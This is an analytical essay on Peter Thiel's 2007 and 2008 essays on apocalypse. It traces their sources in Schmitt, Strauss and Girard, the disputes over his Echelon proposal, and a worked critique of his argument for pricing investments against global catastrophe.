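# Peter Thiel's early essays on apocalypse: "The Straussian Moment" (2007) and "The Optimistic Thought Experiment" (2008)

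## When the essays were written and what they assume

Peter Thiel, an American technology investor born in Germany in 1967, co-founded the online payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. In 2007 and 2008 he published two essays on how to act in a world that technology can destroy. "The Straussian Moment" is a work of political philosophy in which Thiel asks what kind of politics could contain human violence after the attacks of September 11, 2001. "The Optimistic Thought Experiment" is about investing, and in it he asks how a money manager should account for a possible collapse of the world order. Both essays draw on Christian writing about the end of history. Thiel has since lectured widely on the Antichrist, world government and the regulation of artificial intelligence, and the essays are the earliest extended statement of the ideas behind those lectures.

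Most of the first essay's argument comes from three thinkers. Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) was a German legal scholar who joined the Nazi party in 1933 and held that politics is fundamentally the division between friends and enemies. Leo Strauss (1899–1973), a German-Jewish political philosopher who emigrated and taught for many years at the University of Chicago, thought that great writers of the past had hidden their most dangerous teachings between the lines. René Girard (1923–2015), a French literary theorist at Stanford University, argued that human violence comes from imitation and that the first human societies began with the killing of a scapegoat.

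### Girard's circle and the 2004 workshop

Thiel took his undergraduate and law degrees at Stanford, and he was interested early on in Girard's theory that people want things because other people want them. In the 1990s he came to know Girard personally. *From Philosophy to Power*, a Salmagundi piece by a member of a small reading group that Girard led, recalls that Thiel was one of ten or so people who met every two weeks in a trailer left on campus after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake. The piece is a complaint about what the American right has made of Girard, but that is no reason to doubt that Thiel attended. *A Good Contagion*, another insider's portrait of the Stanford circle, describes the theologian Robert Hamerton-Kelly as dominating the conversation but giving way at once whenever Girard softly ventured a comment.

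Schmitt probably reached Thiel through Wolfgang Palaver, an Austrian theologian who applies Girard's ideas to political thought. Palaver (2025), in *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, says he began working on Schmitt during a stay at Stanford in 1991 and 1992, when Thiel was finishing law school there. The Austrian magazine Falter, in a story relayed by The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel Antichrist Fiasco Sparks International Concern*, dates their first meeting to the early 1990s. Palaver was then turning to Schmitt's apocalyptic writings, and above all to the idea of a force that holds the Antichrist back. He gave a paper on it at a conference in Wiesbaden in 1994, because his colleague Raymund Schwager thought that hardly anyone knew the topic, and published it the following year. These sources don't document when Thiel first heard of the idea, but the place and dates fit. Thiel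 also drew on the German scholar Heinrich Meier, whose study of Schmitt and Strauss he quotes extensively in the essay, as Botz-Bornstein points out in *Peter Thiel, The Matrix, and Retrofuturism*.

"The Straussian Moment" began as a talk at "Politics and Apocalypse", a workshop the Stanford Girard Circle held from July 12 to 17, 2004. Hamerton-Kelly was the main force behind the workshop, and Thiel sponsored it. Thirteen people took part, by invitation only. Eight gave papers: Hamerton-Kelly, Palaver, John Ranieri, Fred Lawrence, Thiel, Stefan Rossbach, Paul Caringella and Józef Niewiadomski. Each paper had its own three-hour slot, with plenty of discussion. Girard was entitled to respond first to every paper, and he led a four-hour session at the end. The other four, Sue Lawrence, Gil Bailie, Randy Coleman-Riese and Tim McFadden, came for the discussion.

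The workshop's programme explains much of the structure of Thiel's essay. The subtitle listed Strauss, Schmitt and the political philosopher Eric Voegelin "in mimetic perspective", meaning from the standpoint of Girard's theory of imitation. Thiel takes up Schmitt, then Strauss, and then uses Girard to cast doubt on both, but he leaves out Voegelin. In his own summing-up of the week, Girard objected that philosophers in general claim to stand apart from the violence they describe, and so hide their own share in it.

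The 2004 meeting came about because Hamerton-Kelly had learned that neoconservatives with influence over American foreign policy drew on Strauss, and he wanted to know what a reader of Girard would make of Strauss's thought. The Society Pages' *Thiel* instead gives the premise of the talks as the claim that September 11 demanded "a reexamination of the foundations of modern politics". Those words also appear in Thiel's chapter, so the premise may have been the sponsor's more than the group's.

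The organizers planned a book for 2005, but it came out in 2007. Michigan State University Press published it as *Politics & apocalypse*, edited by Hamerton-Kelly, in the series Studies in Violence, Mimesis, and Culture. Thiel's chapter is on pages 189 to 218. The table of contents differs slightly from the programme. Caringella's paper is missing, Hamerton-Kelly has an introductory essay in place of his talk on the Fourth Gospel, and Girard contributes a chapter, "The Evangelical Subversion of Myth".

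### Three dates for one essay

Commentators disagree about when "The Straussian Moment" was written. Botz-Bornstein dates it to 2002, and Unpopular Front's *Thiel, Schmitt, and Spengler* gives 2004 as the likely date. The Internet Archive's scan of the essay is dated 2007, the year the book was published.

The earliest date cannot be right for the published text of *The Straussian Moment*, in which Thiel contrasts John Locke's mild picture of Christ with "The Passion of Mel Gibson", a film released in February 2004. Five months later he presented a paper under the essay's present title at Stanford. An earlier draft may have existed, but the record contains no evidence of one. Thiel may also have revised the paper between 2004 and 2007, though the body of the chapter mentions no event later than the film. The essay is best treated as a work of 2004, published in 2007.

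Although "The Straussian Moment" appeared in 2007, Thiel wrote it less than three years after the September 11 attacks, while Osama bin Laden was still at large, and its tone of emergency reflects that time. It is odd, then, that he mentions the camps in Afghanistan but not Iraq, which American forces had invaded in March 2003.

The Hoover Institution (2008), a research institute at Stanford, published "The Optimistic Thought Experiment" in its journal Policy Review. Foresight Institute's *Peter Thiel on technology and globalization* places it in the February/March issue. Thiel appears to have written the essay over the preceding year. He describes London property and Chinese shares as they stood in early 2007 and cites central bankers' speeches from that March, but near the end he describes the Federal Reserve's "desperate effort to stave off a recession". So he finished it after the credit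 crisis had begun and some months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008.

In *Peter Thiel's Optimistic Thought Experiment*, Casnocha (2008) recommended Thiel as a thinker worth following and put the length of "The Optimistic Thought Experiment" at 10,000 words. After reading the essay twice, he still did not understand all of it, including the link Thiel proposes between financial bubbles and globalization.

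### Thiel's position in those years

Thiel signed the first essay as president of Clarium Capital, a global macro hedge fund. Such funds bet on large movements in currencies, interest rates, commodities and national markets, so their managers have a professional reason to care about wars and political breakdown. According to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Peter Thiel*, he founded Clarium after eBay bought PayPal for $1.5 billion in 2002, and launched Palantir in 2003. He was also the first outside investor in Facebook, as the host recalls in the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now* (2024), a long interview with Thiel. Stanford Law School's *On Innovation, Entrepreneurialism, and Law* includes the venture capital firm Founders Fund among his ventures, and notes that the Facebook investment put him among the Forbes billionaires before he was forty.

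The timing has encouraged some readers to see the first essay as a charter for Palantir, which sold data analysis to intelligence agencies. The second is more obviously tied to Thiel's business, since he was managing other people's money based on views like those in the essay. Thiel has never disowned the first essay, and in September 2019 he gave a whole interview about it, the Hoover Institution's *Peter Thiel on "The Straussian Moment"* (2019).

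### The biblical words

*Apocalypse* comes from the Greek for "unveiling". It is the first word of the Greek text of Revelation, the last book of the New Testament, and because that book describes famine, plague and war, the word also came to mean catastrophe. Thiel uses it in both senses. In the section on Girard he reminds readers of the original one, because Girard's theory is about unveiling the truth about human violence, and people who know that truth can no longer keep the peace by the old means. According to the publisher's summary of *Politics & apocalypse*, Girard holds that the biblical apocalypse does not involve a vengeful God and instead foretells what human beings are preparing for themselves now that they have the means of global self-destruction. This reading allows Thiel to treat scripture and nuclear strategy as part of the same subject.

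In Revelation, Armageddon is the place where the kings of the earth gather for the final battle. Thiel opens the 2008 essay with Armageddon, and a page later he writes of "a nuclear Armageddon".

The *Antichrist* is the deceiver who, in Christian tradition, rules the world shortly before its end. The word occurs only in the letters of John, but much of the portrait comes from other passages, such as the one about a "man of lawlessness" in the Second Letter to the Thessalonians. Christian writers have equated this man with the Antichrist since the Latin theologian Tertullian, as Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* notes. In the 2007 essay, Thiel introduces the figure through Schmitt, who feared that only the Antichrist could unite all humanity under one order. According to Thiel, the Antichrist does this by seducing people with the promise of "peace and security".

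That phrase comes from 1 Thessalonians 5:3, where Paul warns that when people say "peace and safety" (in the King James Version), sudden destruction will come upon them. The verse makes an ordinary government promise a possible sign of the end. Thiel never uses the word "Antichrist" in the 2008 essay, and an investor skimming it in Policy Review could easily have missed the biblical allusions, but a reader who knew the verse would recognize the warning. He writes in the Hoover Institution text that since the seventeenth century people have looked to a global state or market for "this-worldly peace and security". He adds that Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful sovereign would have to be "the prince of this world", a New Testament name for the devil.

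*Katechon* is Greek for "that which restrains". In 2 Thessalonians 2:6–7, the writer tells his readers that something is holding back the lawless one and will do so until it is out of the way. He refers to it as a thing in verse 6 and a person in verse 7, but doesn't name it because his readers already know what it is. Early interpreters took it to be the Roman Empire, and later ones proposed other powers that kept order. Schmitt built a philosophy of history on the idea. Palaver quotes a private notebook in which Schmitt calls the katechon the only way he can make sense of history as a Christian.

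The katechon holds off chaos, but it also holds off the return of Christ, which Christians are supposed to want. Paul may not have written the letter, either. Palaver cites one scholar who dates it between the year 80 and the early second century, and two others who date it to the fifties but attribute it to a different author. Palaver himself thinks it conflicts with Paul's first letter, because the katechon offers the security that Paul tells people to distrust. That conflict is a problem for any politics based on these verses.

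The katechon, a prominent idea in Thiel's later lectures, barely figures in these essays. The word appears once in the body of the 2007 chapter, where Thiel says that Strauss's project is meant to preserve the katechon but may hasten the end instead. It does not appear in the 2008 essay.

### The question the essays share

Both essays make two assumptions. The first is that the means of destruction are spreading. In 2007 Thiel writes of a point at which "a tiny number of people could inflict unprecedented levels of damage and death". In 2008 he lists engineered viruses, "murderous robots", self-replicating nanotechnology and briefcase bombs, but treats nuclear weapons as the clearest case. He counts five declared nuclear states in the Cold War and two more since, with Israel and North Korea as probable additions, and asks what happens if there are 20 by 2020 or 50 by 2050. He says that at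 some number of nuclear states, no stable balance exists. He does not argue for a particular number, and the spread has been slower than his figures suggest, with nine nuclear states in 2020. But his claim requires only that the number keep rising, and a slower spread does not rule that out.

Thiel's other assumption is that people will not become gentler in time to make such weapons safe. The 2007 essay bases this on Girard's theory of rivalry. The 2008 essay refers to "the difficulty of improving human nature" without arguing for it, so its readers would have had to find the argument in the earlier essay.

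Given both assumptions, Thiel finds it strange that respectable opinion is so calm. "The Straussian Moment" argues that modern political thought treats people as rational economic actors and cannot explain those who will die for God or glory. "The Optimistic Thought Experiment" makes a similar complaint about finance. Newspapers report threats to the whole world in their news pages, while their business pages continue as if nothing were wrong. Each investor has a reason to ignore these threats. A fund manager, for example, gains nothing by preparing for a thermonuclear war, because there would be no funds left to manage afterward.

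In both essays, Thiel asks how someone with power or money should act when catastrophe is possible but the institutions around them proceed as though it were not. In 2007 he asks what "the Christian statesman or stateswoman" must do in the time that remains, and in 2008 he asks how investors who bet on the course of the whole world should factor the risk of its collapse into their decisions.

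## "The Straussian Moment": which politics can contain violence

Thiel reaches his Christian statesman only at the end of "The Straussian Moment". He first asks whether prosperity can bring peace, then whether Locke, Schmitt or Strauss has a better answer. He finds a fault in each before turning to Girard.

### Violence without poverty

After the Second World War, Western governments sent hundreds of billions of dollars to poor countries in cheap loans and grants. As Thiel tells it, the theory was that growth would bring peace, and that families like the Rockefellers could keep their fortunes by giving some of the money away. He doubts that the transfers ever produced much growth, but his main objection is that the September 11 attackers did not come from the favelas of Rio de Janeiro or the starving peasants of Burkina Faso. He describes the hijackers as upper-middle-class Saudis, often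 with college degrees, led by the heir to a fortune worth about $250 million. He concludes that economic accounts of politics are "incomplete", which is a weaker claim than saying poverty has nothing to do with violence.

Research mostly supports the weaker claim. In 2003 the economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková compared Hezbollah fighters who had died in action with the Lebanese population and found that the fighters were better educated and slightly less likely to be poor. Thiel's portrait of the September 11 attackers has less support. The 9/11 Commission's report, published five days after the Stanford workshop ended, found that most of the "muscle" hijackers, whose job was to control the passengers, were unemployed and had at most a high school education. It also found that bin Laden had received about $1 million a year from his family until 1994, rather than a vast inheritance.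 The pilots were better educated, but three of the four were not Saudi.

The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita pointed out in 2005 that terrorist groups pick the most capable of their volunteers. A bad economy could therefore produce more volunteers even if the attackers are educated.

### Locke's unknowable "X"

Thiel thinks older Western thought accounted for the people whom economic theories miss, those who seek glory for God or country. It came in two forms, the citizen's ethic, which he calls Athens, and the Christian's, which he calls Jerusalem. He follows the French philosopher Pierre Manent in thinking that each discredited the other, since the citizen saw no point in penance and the Christian saw no point in dying for a state. Europe's rulers tried to restore agreement by force, which led to the Thirty Years' War. In 1648 they gave up and let each sovereign settle religion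 at home, and polite people learned not to argue about virtue or the purpose of human life. Thiel calls this a "strategic retreat" from questions about human nature, which people stopped asking because they had been killing one another over the answers.

The English philosopher John Locke (1632–1704) provided a theory for the retreat. He argued that people perceive only the effects of things, never their underlying substance. If that is also true of human beings, nobody can know what a person is or what a person is for. Thiel calls the result an unknowable "X". The notes to his chapter, reproduced in the Spanish translation *El Momento Straussiano*, show that he took the label and much of the interpretation from Manent. Rights follow from this ignorance, because if nobody knows what human beings are for, nobody has the authority to tell them what to believe, say or buy.

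Property originally acquired by theft is an awkward case for this theory. Locke's reply, as Thiel reconstructs it, is that labor supplies most of the value of things and nature very little, so thieves will fall behind people who work and trade, and will eventually own only a small share of the world's wealth. Thiel's counterexample is oil. Most of its value is already in the ground, and extracting and refining it adds proportionately little, so a despot who seizes an oil field can stay rich without following any of Locke's rules. Bin Laden fits the argument only loosely, since his family made its money in construction, although its main customer was a kingdom living on oil. Thiel grants that power may still pass to law-abiding societies in the long run, but he worries that fanatics with money and modern weapons may destroy those societies first.

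Many scholars would reject this version of Locke. John Dunn and Jeremy Waldron, for example, argue that his politics rests on his Christianity. On their reading, people have rights because God made them and they belong to him. Locke also thought that reason could demonstrate morality as rigorously as mathematics, and he refused to tolerate atheists. Both views are hard to reconcile with an unknowable X. Thiel, like Strauss, reads Locke as a cautious writer whose piety is partly a disguise. If Dunn and Waldron are right, Locke gave the American founders a definite view of human nature, so it is harder to blame him for making them forget the question.

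In his 2019 interview about the essay, Thiel still thought that people had abandoned the question, but, according to the Hoover Institution's summary, he emphasized that they now believe in the power of the will and no longer trust the intellect. He dated the start of this change to 1969, when the Woodstock festival took place three weeks after the Moon landing. According to David Perell's notes on the interview, he called for a return to "intellect, mind, and rationality as core values". That is hard to reconcile with John Ganz's reading of the essay, in Unpopular Front, as a wholesale rejection of the Enlightenment, though Thiel was speaking fifteen years after he wrote the essay.

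### Schmitt's enemies and Schmitt's Antichrist

Schmitt agrees with Locke that people will never settle questions about religion, virtue or human nature, but unlike Locke, he concludes that they therefore have to take sides on them, and that politics is where they do it. He argues that a group that announces it has no enemies still has them, and has only made itself easier to defeat. His examples include the Kellogg Pact of 1928, in which governments outlawed war, and the French aristocrats who praised the natural goodness of the people shortly before the Revolution.

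Thiel applies this to the years after September 11. Bin Laden thought he was fighting for something more important than life, while Western governments thought they were policing a few criminals. If everyone on one side values life above all else, Thiel argues, they will all run away, and their side will eventually lose however rich or well armed it is. Schmitt's remedy would be a new crusade. If the West could recover the crusaders' faith and treat Islam as its "providential enemy", Thiel writes, it might win, but it would have given up whatever distinguished it from its attackers. On Schmitt's assumptions, the West "must lose the war or lose its identity".

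Paul Leslie, in Salmagundi, accuses Thiel of branding Islam the providential enemy and calling for a holy war against it, but Thiel uses the phrase as part of a supposition and argues that such a war would defeat itself. Leslie has a stronger objection to Thiel's use of the line "the enemy is our own question as a figure" to argue that people cannot escape politics. He traces the line to Schmitt's friend, the poet Theodor Däubler, and argues that in Meier's book, where Thiel found it, it means that people learn who they are from those they oppose. Leslie also notes that Thiel says nuclear weapons made Schmitt's drastic solutions impossible after 1945, and does not mention the Holocaust.

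The West has fared better since 2001 than Thiel's dilemma implies. Al-Qaeda had no means of conquering a Western country, and in the two decades after September 11 it never carried out a second attack on that scale, although no Western government declared a crusade. A defender of the argument could reply that secret prisons, torture and mass surveillance were the loss of identity. But that would be only a partial loss, which Thiel's dilemma doesn't allow for.

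The opposite danger is that everyone gives up politics at once. Here Thiel is mostly reporting Schmitt, which some readers miss. *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (Cesarale and Pasquinelli, 2026), for example, presents the statement that a world state is "a logical impossibility" as Thiel's own conclusion. The claim is Schmitt's. He defines politics as friends against enemies, so a state that includes everyone has no enemy and is not a political body. But Schmitt allowed that humanity might lose the political altogether. The philosopher Alexandre Kojève had imagined the result as the end of humanity proper, with people putting up buildings as birds build nests. Schmitt imagined a world of culture, economics and entertainment, and asked who would hold the "frightening power" of its worldwide economic and technical organization.

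Thiel attributes to Schmitt a fear of the Antichrist. In the passage that Thiel quotes by way of Meier, the Antichrist imitates God by remaking the world. He subdues nature and supplies every comfort, and people who believe that everything has been taken care of stop making the decisions on which their souls depend. Thiel adds his own examples, the virtual worlds of the novel *Snow Crash* and the film *The Matrix*, and says in his own voice that the price of such a life is "always too high". In the section's last sentence, the Antichrist swindles people out of their souls by making them forget they have any. Thiel doesn't attribute this claim to anyone, so it is hard to tell whether he is still speaking for Schmitt. He does not name any existing institution as the Antichrist's forerunner, or explain why people who have stopped killing one another over the great questions must also stop asking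 them.

### Strauss, secrecy and Echelon

Thiel now declares an impasse, since the Enlightenment cannot defend itself and Schmitt's alternative is too violent for a world with nuclear weapons. Strauss seems to offer a way between them. He thought great writers had known a truth about human nature and hidden it because it was dangerous to them and to their cities. In his example, a historian in a totalitarian country defends the official doctrine at length but slips in three or four lively sentences that make an alert reader doubt it. One of the hidden truths is that great societies begin in crime. Rome began with the murder of Remus, and Strauss hints that even America owed some of its greatness to departures from freedom and justice.

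On this view, decent governments sometimes do indecent things. Strauss held that some ends always rank above others, but that no rule of conduct holds in every situation. When a society's existence is at stake, a savage enemy may force it into reprisals whose limits nobody can set in advance, and the same may apply to subversives at home. Strauss would rather keep such measures out of public view. *Peter Thiel's Gospel Part II* (Onishi, 2025) quotes a summary by the writer Damon Linker, in which the "most competent and most conscientious statesman" decides when a situation is extreme. Thiel offers no way to correct a statesman who decides wrongly, and secrecy would make the mistake harder to discover.

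Thiel's own objection is that someone who has learned that the city rests on a crime can no longer defend it unreflectively. People who act on this knowledge may weaken the loyalty they set out to protect. Thiel writes that the Straussian project is meant to preserve the katechon but becomes a "hastener against its will". The expression is Schmitt's, from 1942. Cesarale and Pasquinelli explain that Schmitt thought Franklin Roosevelt's America could have restrained the drift toward a single world order but was speeding it up instead.

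After raising this doubt, Thiel looks for what a Straussian could still do. The American constitution is an obstacle because its checks and balances stop any one ambitious person from rebuilding the republic. But intelligence services work partly outside it. Strauss wrote that even the most just society needs espionage, which requires it to suspend some rules of natural right. In the essay's most disputed sentence, Thiel writes that instead of the United Nations and its endless debates, "we should consider Echelon", by which he means covert cooperation among intelligence agencies worldwide. He expects it to lead to a "truly global pax Americana", a peace kept by American power.

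Echelon was a real system, but it did not coordinate the world's intelligence services. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2001 that the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly ran a network for intercepting communications. It had been running for decades by the time of the September 11 attacks and did not prevent them. That failure doesn't refute Thiel's proposal, since the 9/11 Commission blamed American agencies for failing to share what they knew. But a worldwide intelligence network raises the question that Thiel has just quoted from Schmitt, about who would hold the power.

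### Whose proposal is it?

Most commentators take the Echelon sentence as Thiel's own advice. Ganz calls it an endorsement of an "extra-judicial, extra-parliamentary global espionage network". Cesarale and Pasquinelli think Thiel was supplying the theory and the publicity for Palantir, then about a year old. Onishi calls Palantir the application of what Thiel took from Strauss, and Leslie thinks the company fits the essay's picture of leaders who sometimes act in secret. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) is milder, saying that Thiel "ultimately seems to endorse" Strauss's middle course.

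Thiel could also be speaking here for an imagined follower of Strauss. The paragraph begins with what Strauss "reminds us" of. In the next one Thiel defends "the philosopher" against liberal critics, and a few lines later he writes "For the Straussian". He then opens the section on Girard with the suspicion that the Straussian project is missing something fundamental. Leslie weakens his case by ignoring this framing. He quotes a framework "outside the checks and balances" as Thiel's solution, but in the essay those words are part of the liberal critics' complaint.

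This reading does not clear Thiel entirely. At the end of the essay he says that the Christian statesman must diverge from Strauss "in one decisive respect", by knowing that the modern age will not last, but he never withdraws the proposal about Echelon. Most likely he was setting out what a Straussian would recommend, found it attractive, and thought it insufficient but not wrong. The passage offers little as a programme for Palantir, since it mentions no company, software or data analysis, and Echelon was an arrangement among governments. Still, Thiel had just founded a business that stood to profit if governments took the advice, and the chapter identifies him only as president of his hedge fund.

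A related dispute concerns the lines that follow, where Thiel says that a Straussian could have no fundamental disagreement with the end of *The Decline of the West*, by the German historian Oswald Spengler, and quotes it in German. In that passage, Spengler announces that "Caesarism" is about to inherit the rule of money, and that people are free only to do what is necessary or to do nothing. Leslie believes that these sentences are the essay's real conclusion, hidden as Strauss's historian hid his, and that the peaceful ending is a decoy. Liberties adds that Thiel translates the passage in a footnote but leaves out Caesarism, which would support Leslie's reading. But it rejects Leslie's method because it lets readers dismiss anything inconvenient as camouflage. Crooked Timber's *Leo Strauss and Mother Night* makes much the same objection to Straussian reading in general.

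The political philosopher Michael Millerman objects more simply, in The European Conservative, that Strauss and Spengler are "poles apart". Spengler wrote about destiny and blood, and Strauss about the search for wisdom. In the 2019 interview, Thiel said nothing about history is automatic or deterministic, which a convinced follower of Spengler would not say.

### Girard and the end of limited violence

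Girard's theory starts from imitation. People copy one another's desires, just as they learn language by copying, so they end up pursuing the same things. Humans imitate better than other animals and have no instincts strong enough to stop the resulting rivalry. Girard found absurd the Enlightenment idea that people caught in a war of all against all would sit down and agree on a social contract. In 2019 Thiel called this idea perhaps the "central lie" of the Enlightenment. In Girard's account, the fighters copy one another's hatred until they all turn on a single victim, whose death brings peace. The survivors convince themselves that the victim was guilty and had great power, and religion and government grow out of the rituals that repeat the killing.

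This founding murder keeps the peace only while people believe in the victim's guilt. Girard thinks that people have slowly learned from the Judeo-Christian revelation that the victim is innocent, and that they cannot unlearn it. The old myths also defined which violence was legitimate, so that a sacrifice could serve as a small amount of violence that protected the community from a larger amount. Without the myths, people have no way to distinguish the two. Thiel sees the result in terrorism, which ignores borders, kills civilians and children, and in suicide attacks even removes the distinction between killer and victim.

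Nuclear weapons make the loss urgent. Thiel can just barely imagine a stable standoff among a handful of nuclear states. But if other states want the bomb because powerful states have it, that number will grow. Prestige is one motive among several. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in the 1990s that states build nuclear weapons for security, for domestic political reasons or as symbols of status. The wish for status can also lead a state to give up its weapons, as South Africa did partly to improve its standing with other governments.

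The claim that there was a founding murder is harder to check, because Girard infers the murder from myths that he thinks conceal it. He can therefore count a myth with no murder in it as a successful concealment.

Leslie, who belonged to Girard's reading group, objects that Thiel has turned their teacher into a pessimist. Girard called imitation "intrinsically good" because it opens people to one another, and he was unconvinced that humans are inherently violent or inherently gentle. After September 11 he asked for a renewed "ideology of liberalism and progress". Thiel does write that there is nothing wrong with imitation itself, so he distorts Girard only in emphasis. But Thiel does not consider that people might imitate restraint, and if they can, there may be more ways to contain violence than he allows.

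Strauss could accept the founding murder and still deny that politics is about to end. Thiel reduces the disagreement between Strauss and Girard to a question of time. Strauss would say that most people will refuse to believe so shocking a truth and that a philosophical elite can keep it to themselves, while Girard expects events to teach it to everyone. Millerman replies that, for Strauss, the truth will never become common knowledge because human nature does not change. On this view, politics will always have to restrain violence and can never overcome it, and Thiel's title is wiser than his conclusion. Millerman also corrects Thiel's claim that Strauss thought the modern age would be permanent.

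Leslie unintentionally supplies some evidence for Millerman. JD Vance, who became vice president in 2025, wrote in 2020 that Girard had shown him he must stop scapegoating. But knowing Girard's theory did not stop him from helping to spread a false story during the 2024 campaign that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating people's pets. Girard had a partial answer to this. He told the reading group in 1993 that people could now be violent only "against the violent ones", and that they always claimed to be fighting someone else's violence. Vance likewise said he was drawing attention to the suffering of Americans. But if accusers adapt this easily, exposing the scapegoat mechanism may change how people excuse violence without removing the limits on it.

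### "In every close case"

Thiel sides with Girard, and this rules out most of what his Christian statesman or stateswoman might do. They cannot return to Schmitt's politics or rely on the Enlightenment's comforting phrases, which Thiel says have become "deadly falsehoods". Anyone who withdraws to study the Bible and wait for the Second Coming has stopped being a statesman. Thiel leaves them with the rule that, in deciding how to mix violence and peace, they should side with peace "in every close case", because all injustices will one day come to light and the people who committed them will answer for them. This reasoning counts against Strauss's veil, and so against at least some of what secret services do.

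Leslie finds the advice an anticlimax after so much talk of apocalypse, and according to Liberties it could have come from "a centrist European bureaucrat". Thiel limits the advice to "every close case", where the arguments for force and for restraint are about equal, and leaves the statesman free to use force when they are not. The Spanish translator turned "in every close case" into "in all cases", which would make Thiel a pacifist.

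Thiel admits that no formula determines which cases are close. A leader who accepts what Strauss wrote about extreme situations could call any serious threat extreme and never apply the tiebreaker. The invasion of Iraq would have been an obvious test. But many of its supporters thought the danger was plain, and many of its opponents saw no good case for war at all, so neither would have called it close.

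## "The Optimistic Thought Experiment": investing when the world might end

Thiel writes the Hoover Institution essay from the point of view of an investor. Most investors, unlike statesmen, can't try to prevent a catastrophe and can only decide what to own before it comes. Thiel defines a "secular apocalypse" as any world in which capitalism fails. This includes human extinction, most likely through a runaway technology, but also wars and crises severe enough to drive the developed world into fascism or anarchy. Thiel's main calculation is wrong because he leaves out the many such worlds in which people would still be alive.

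Thiel thinks nobody can make money by betting on the end of the world. Someone who locks gold coins in a chest misses great opportunities if the world carries on, and has nothing to buy with the coins if it ends. Professional pessimists have also been wrong for so long that most have no capital left to invest. A commenter on *Apocalypse and Bubbles*, a post by the venture capitalist Fred Wilson on AVC, had a simpler explanation for investors' calm. Fund managers earn a lot when they win and only slightly less when they lose, so they make large bets whether or not a catastrophe is likely.

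Thiel therefore asks instead what must happen for the world to avoid a secular apocalypse, and which investments would then do surprisingly well. He writes that an investor who never thinks about forest fires will undervalue the trees that can survive one. If people get through a dangerous century, something will have protected them, and the investor should own it now.

His main candidate is an industry he calls "New Defense", which would protect people against destructive technologies as they spread. He accuses the existing defense industry of building new contraptions for killing large numbers of people, and Silicon Valley's venture capitalists of being short-sighted. He doesn't mention Palantir and, as one of Wilson's readers complained, he doesn't say what New Defense would make.

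Even if the world needs such an industry, its shareholders may not get rich. A system for detecting engineered viruses protects people who never paid for it, so governments usually have to fund it. Thiel gives an example of the problem in a note on Louisiana. He thinks the territory is now worth more than all of France, but the French speculators who bet on it in the eighteenth century captured almost none of that wealth.

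### Why investors must bet on globalization

Thiel defines globalization as the breaking down of barriers between nations, which brings a world market in economics and the rise of transnational elites and organizations in politics. He grants that individuals and small communities can opt out, but argues that the whole world cannot. In his view, a worldwide campaign against globalization either contradicts itself or hides a bad version of globalization, such as a world communist revolution. Even North Korea exports missiles and counterfeit money so that its rulers can import cognac and German cars. Thiel concludes that globalization can end only by accident, in a world war that nobody would win, because people will not choose to end it and could not agree to do so. Investors therefore "have no choice but to bet on globalization".

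The argument overlooks that governments can retreat from globalization one at a time. Thiel mentions the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930, which needed only the American Congress and president. In 2016 Britain voted to leave the European Union, and in 2025 the United States raised its average tariff to the highest level since the 1930s. Neither decision required a worldwide movement or led to a world war. Near the end of the essay, Thiel himself expects globalization to wane for a while and warns readers not to confuse a backlash with the end of the world. An investor could do well during a long, partial retreat, for example by owning a steelmaker protected by tariffs.

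### A share worth $10 or $100

Thiel illustrates the bet with a share that will be worth $100 if globalization succeeds. He puts the chance of success at 1 in 10 and calls the other case "too terrible to consider". In theory the share is worth $10, but "in every world where investors survive, it will be worth $100". He asks whether it would make sense to pay more than $10, or any price up to $100, and leaves the question open.

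The answer depends on what the buyer gives up. Someone who would otherwise spend the money on a holiday should pay no more than $10, ignoring discounting and risk aversion, because nine times in ten the share will pay nothing. But for someone who would otherwise hold cash, the share is worth $100 if the catastrophe would make cash worthless too. The share and $100 in cash would then be worth the same in every future, so the 1-in-10 chance doesn't affect the price.

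Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, give the general rule. The price of an asset is the expected value of its future payment Y multiplied by a weight M, which measures how much investors value a dollar in each possible future. If everyone is dead, M is zero. For two assets that pay Y and Y′ on the same date, the ratio of their prices is

E[MY | M > 0] / E[MY′ | M > 0],

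where E is the expected value and M > 0 picks out the futures in which money still matters to someone. The chance of extinction appears in both prices and cancels. So Thiel's intuition is sound as long as the catastrophe leaves no one alive.

The argument fails for collapses that people survive. Suppose, with illustrative numbers that are not Thiel's, that there is a 10 percent chance of success, a 60 percent chance of extinction, and a 30 percent chance of a collapse in which cash keeps its value but the share becomes worthless. The expected payment on the share is still $10. But cash is now useful in two of the three futures, so the share is worth 10/(0.1 + 0.3) = $25 in cash. Money might also matter more in a collapse, when it could buy food or a way out of the country. If a dollar matters three times as much there, the share is worth 10/(0.1 + 0.9) = $10, and the premium disappears.

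Thiel cannot set these cases aside, because he counts fascism and anarchy as secular apocalypses. Another of Wilson's commenters made the same objection without the arithmetic. He wrote that investors could ignore a nuclear war that killed everyone, but they have to price a "mini-apocalypse" the size of September 11 or somewhat larger. Some evidence suggests that they do. In a University of Chicago dissertation on the Cuban Missile Crisis, Finer found that shares fell further in companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles.

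Some collapses would make shares a better holding than cash. In the German hyperinflation of 1923, cash became worthless while shares kept part of their value, so someone who feared a repeat had a reason to pay more for shares. But investors can only reason this way if they think about the collapse in detail, which Thiel's example discourages.

### Selling insurance against the end

Thiel describes insurance against global catastrophe as the reverse of the same investment. The seller collects premiums now and pays out only in a disaster. He finds it striking that Warren Buffett, whom many consider the greatest investor ever, had moved his company, Berkshire Hathaway, toward insurance and reinsurance (insuring other insurers). In note 26 he goes through four outcomes. In a quiet year, the insurer keeps the whole premium. After a disaster like September 11, it loses money but then raises its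 prices. After something worse, such as a surprise nuclear bomb, a government bailout or the cancellation of policies limits its losses. In the last case, no market or government remains, and perhaps no one is left to file a claim.

Thiel recognizes that someone who sells insurance against a catastrophe can profit in the worlds that survive, even if the price was too low. Suppose an insurer charges $5 a year for a policy that pays $100 in a disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 10. It should have charged at least $10, but in nine years out of ten it will report a profit of $5. If the disaster also destroys the insurer, nobody will see the loss in its accounts. If a government bails the insurer out, taxpayers bear some of the cost that the premium should have covered.

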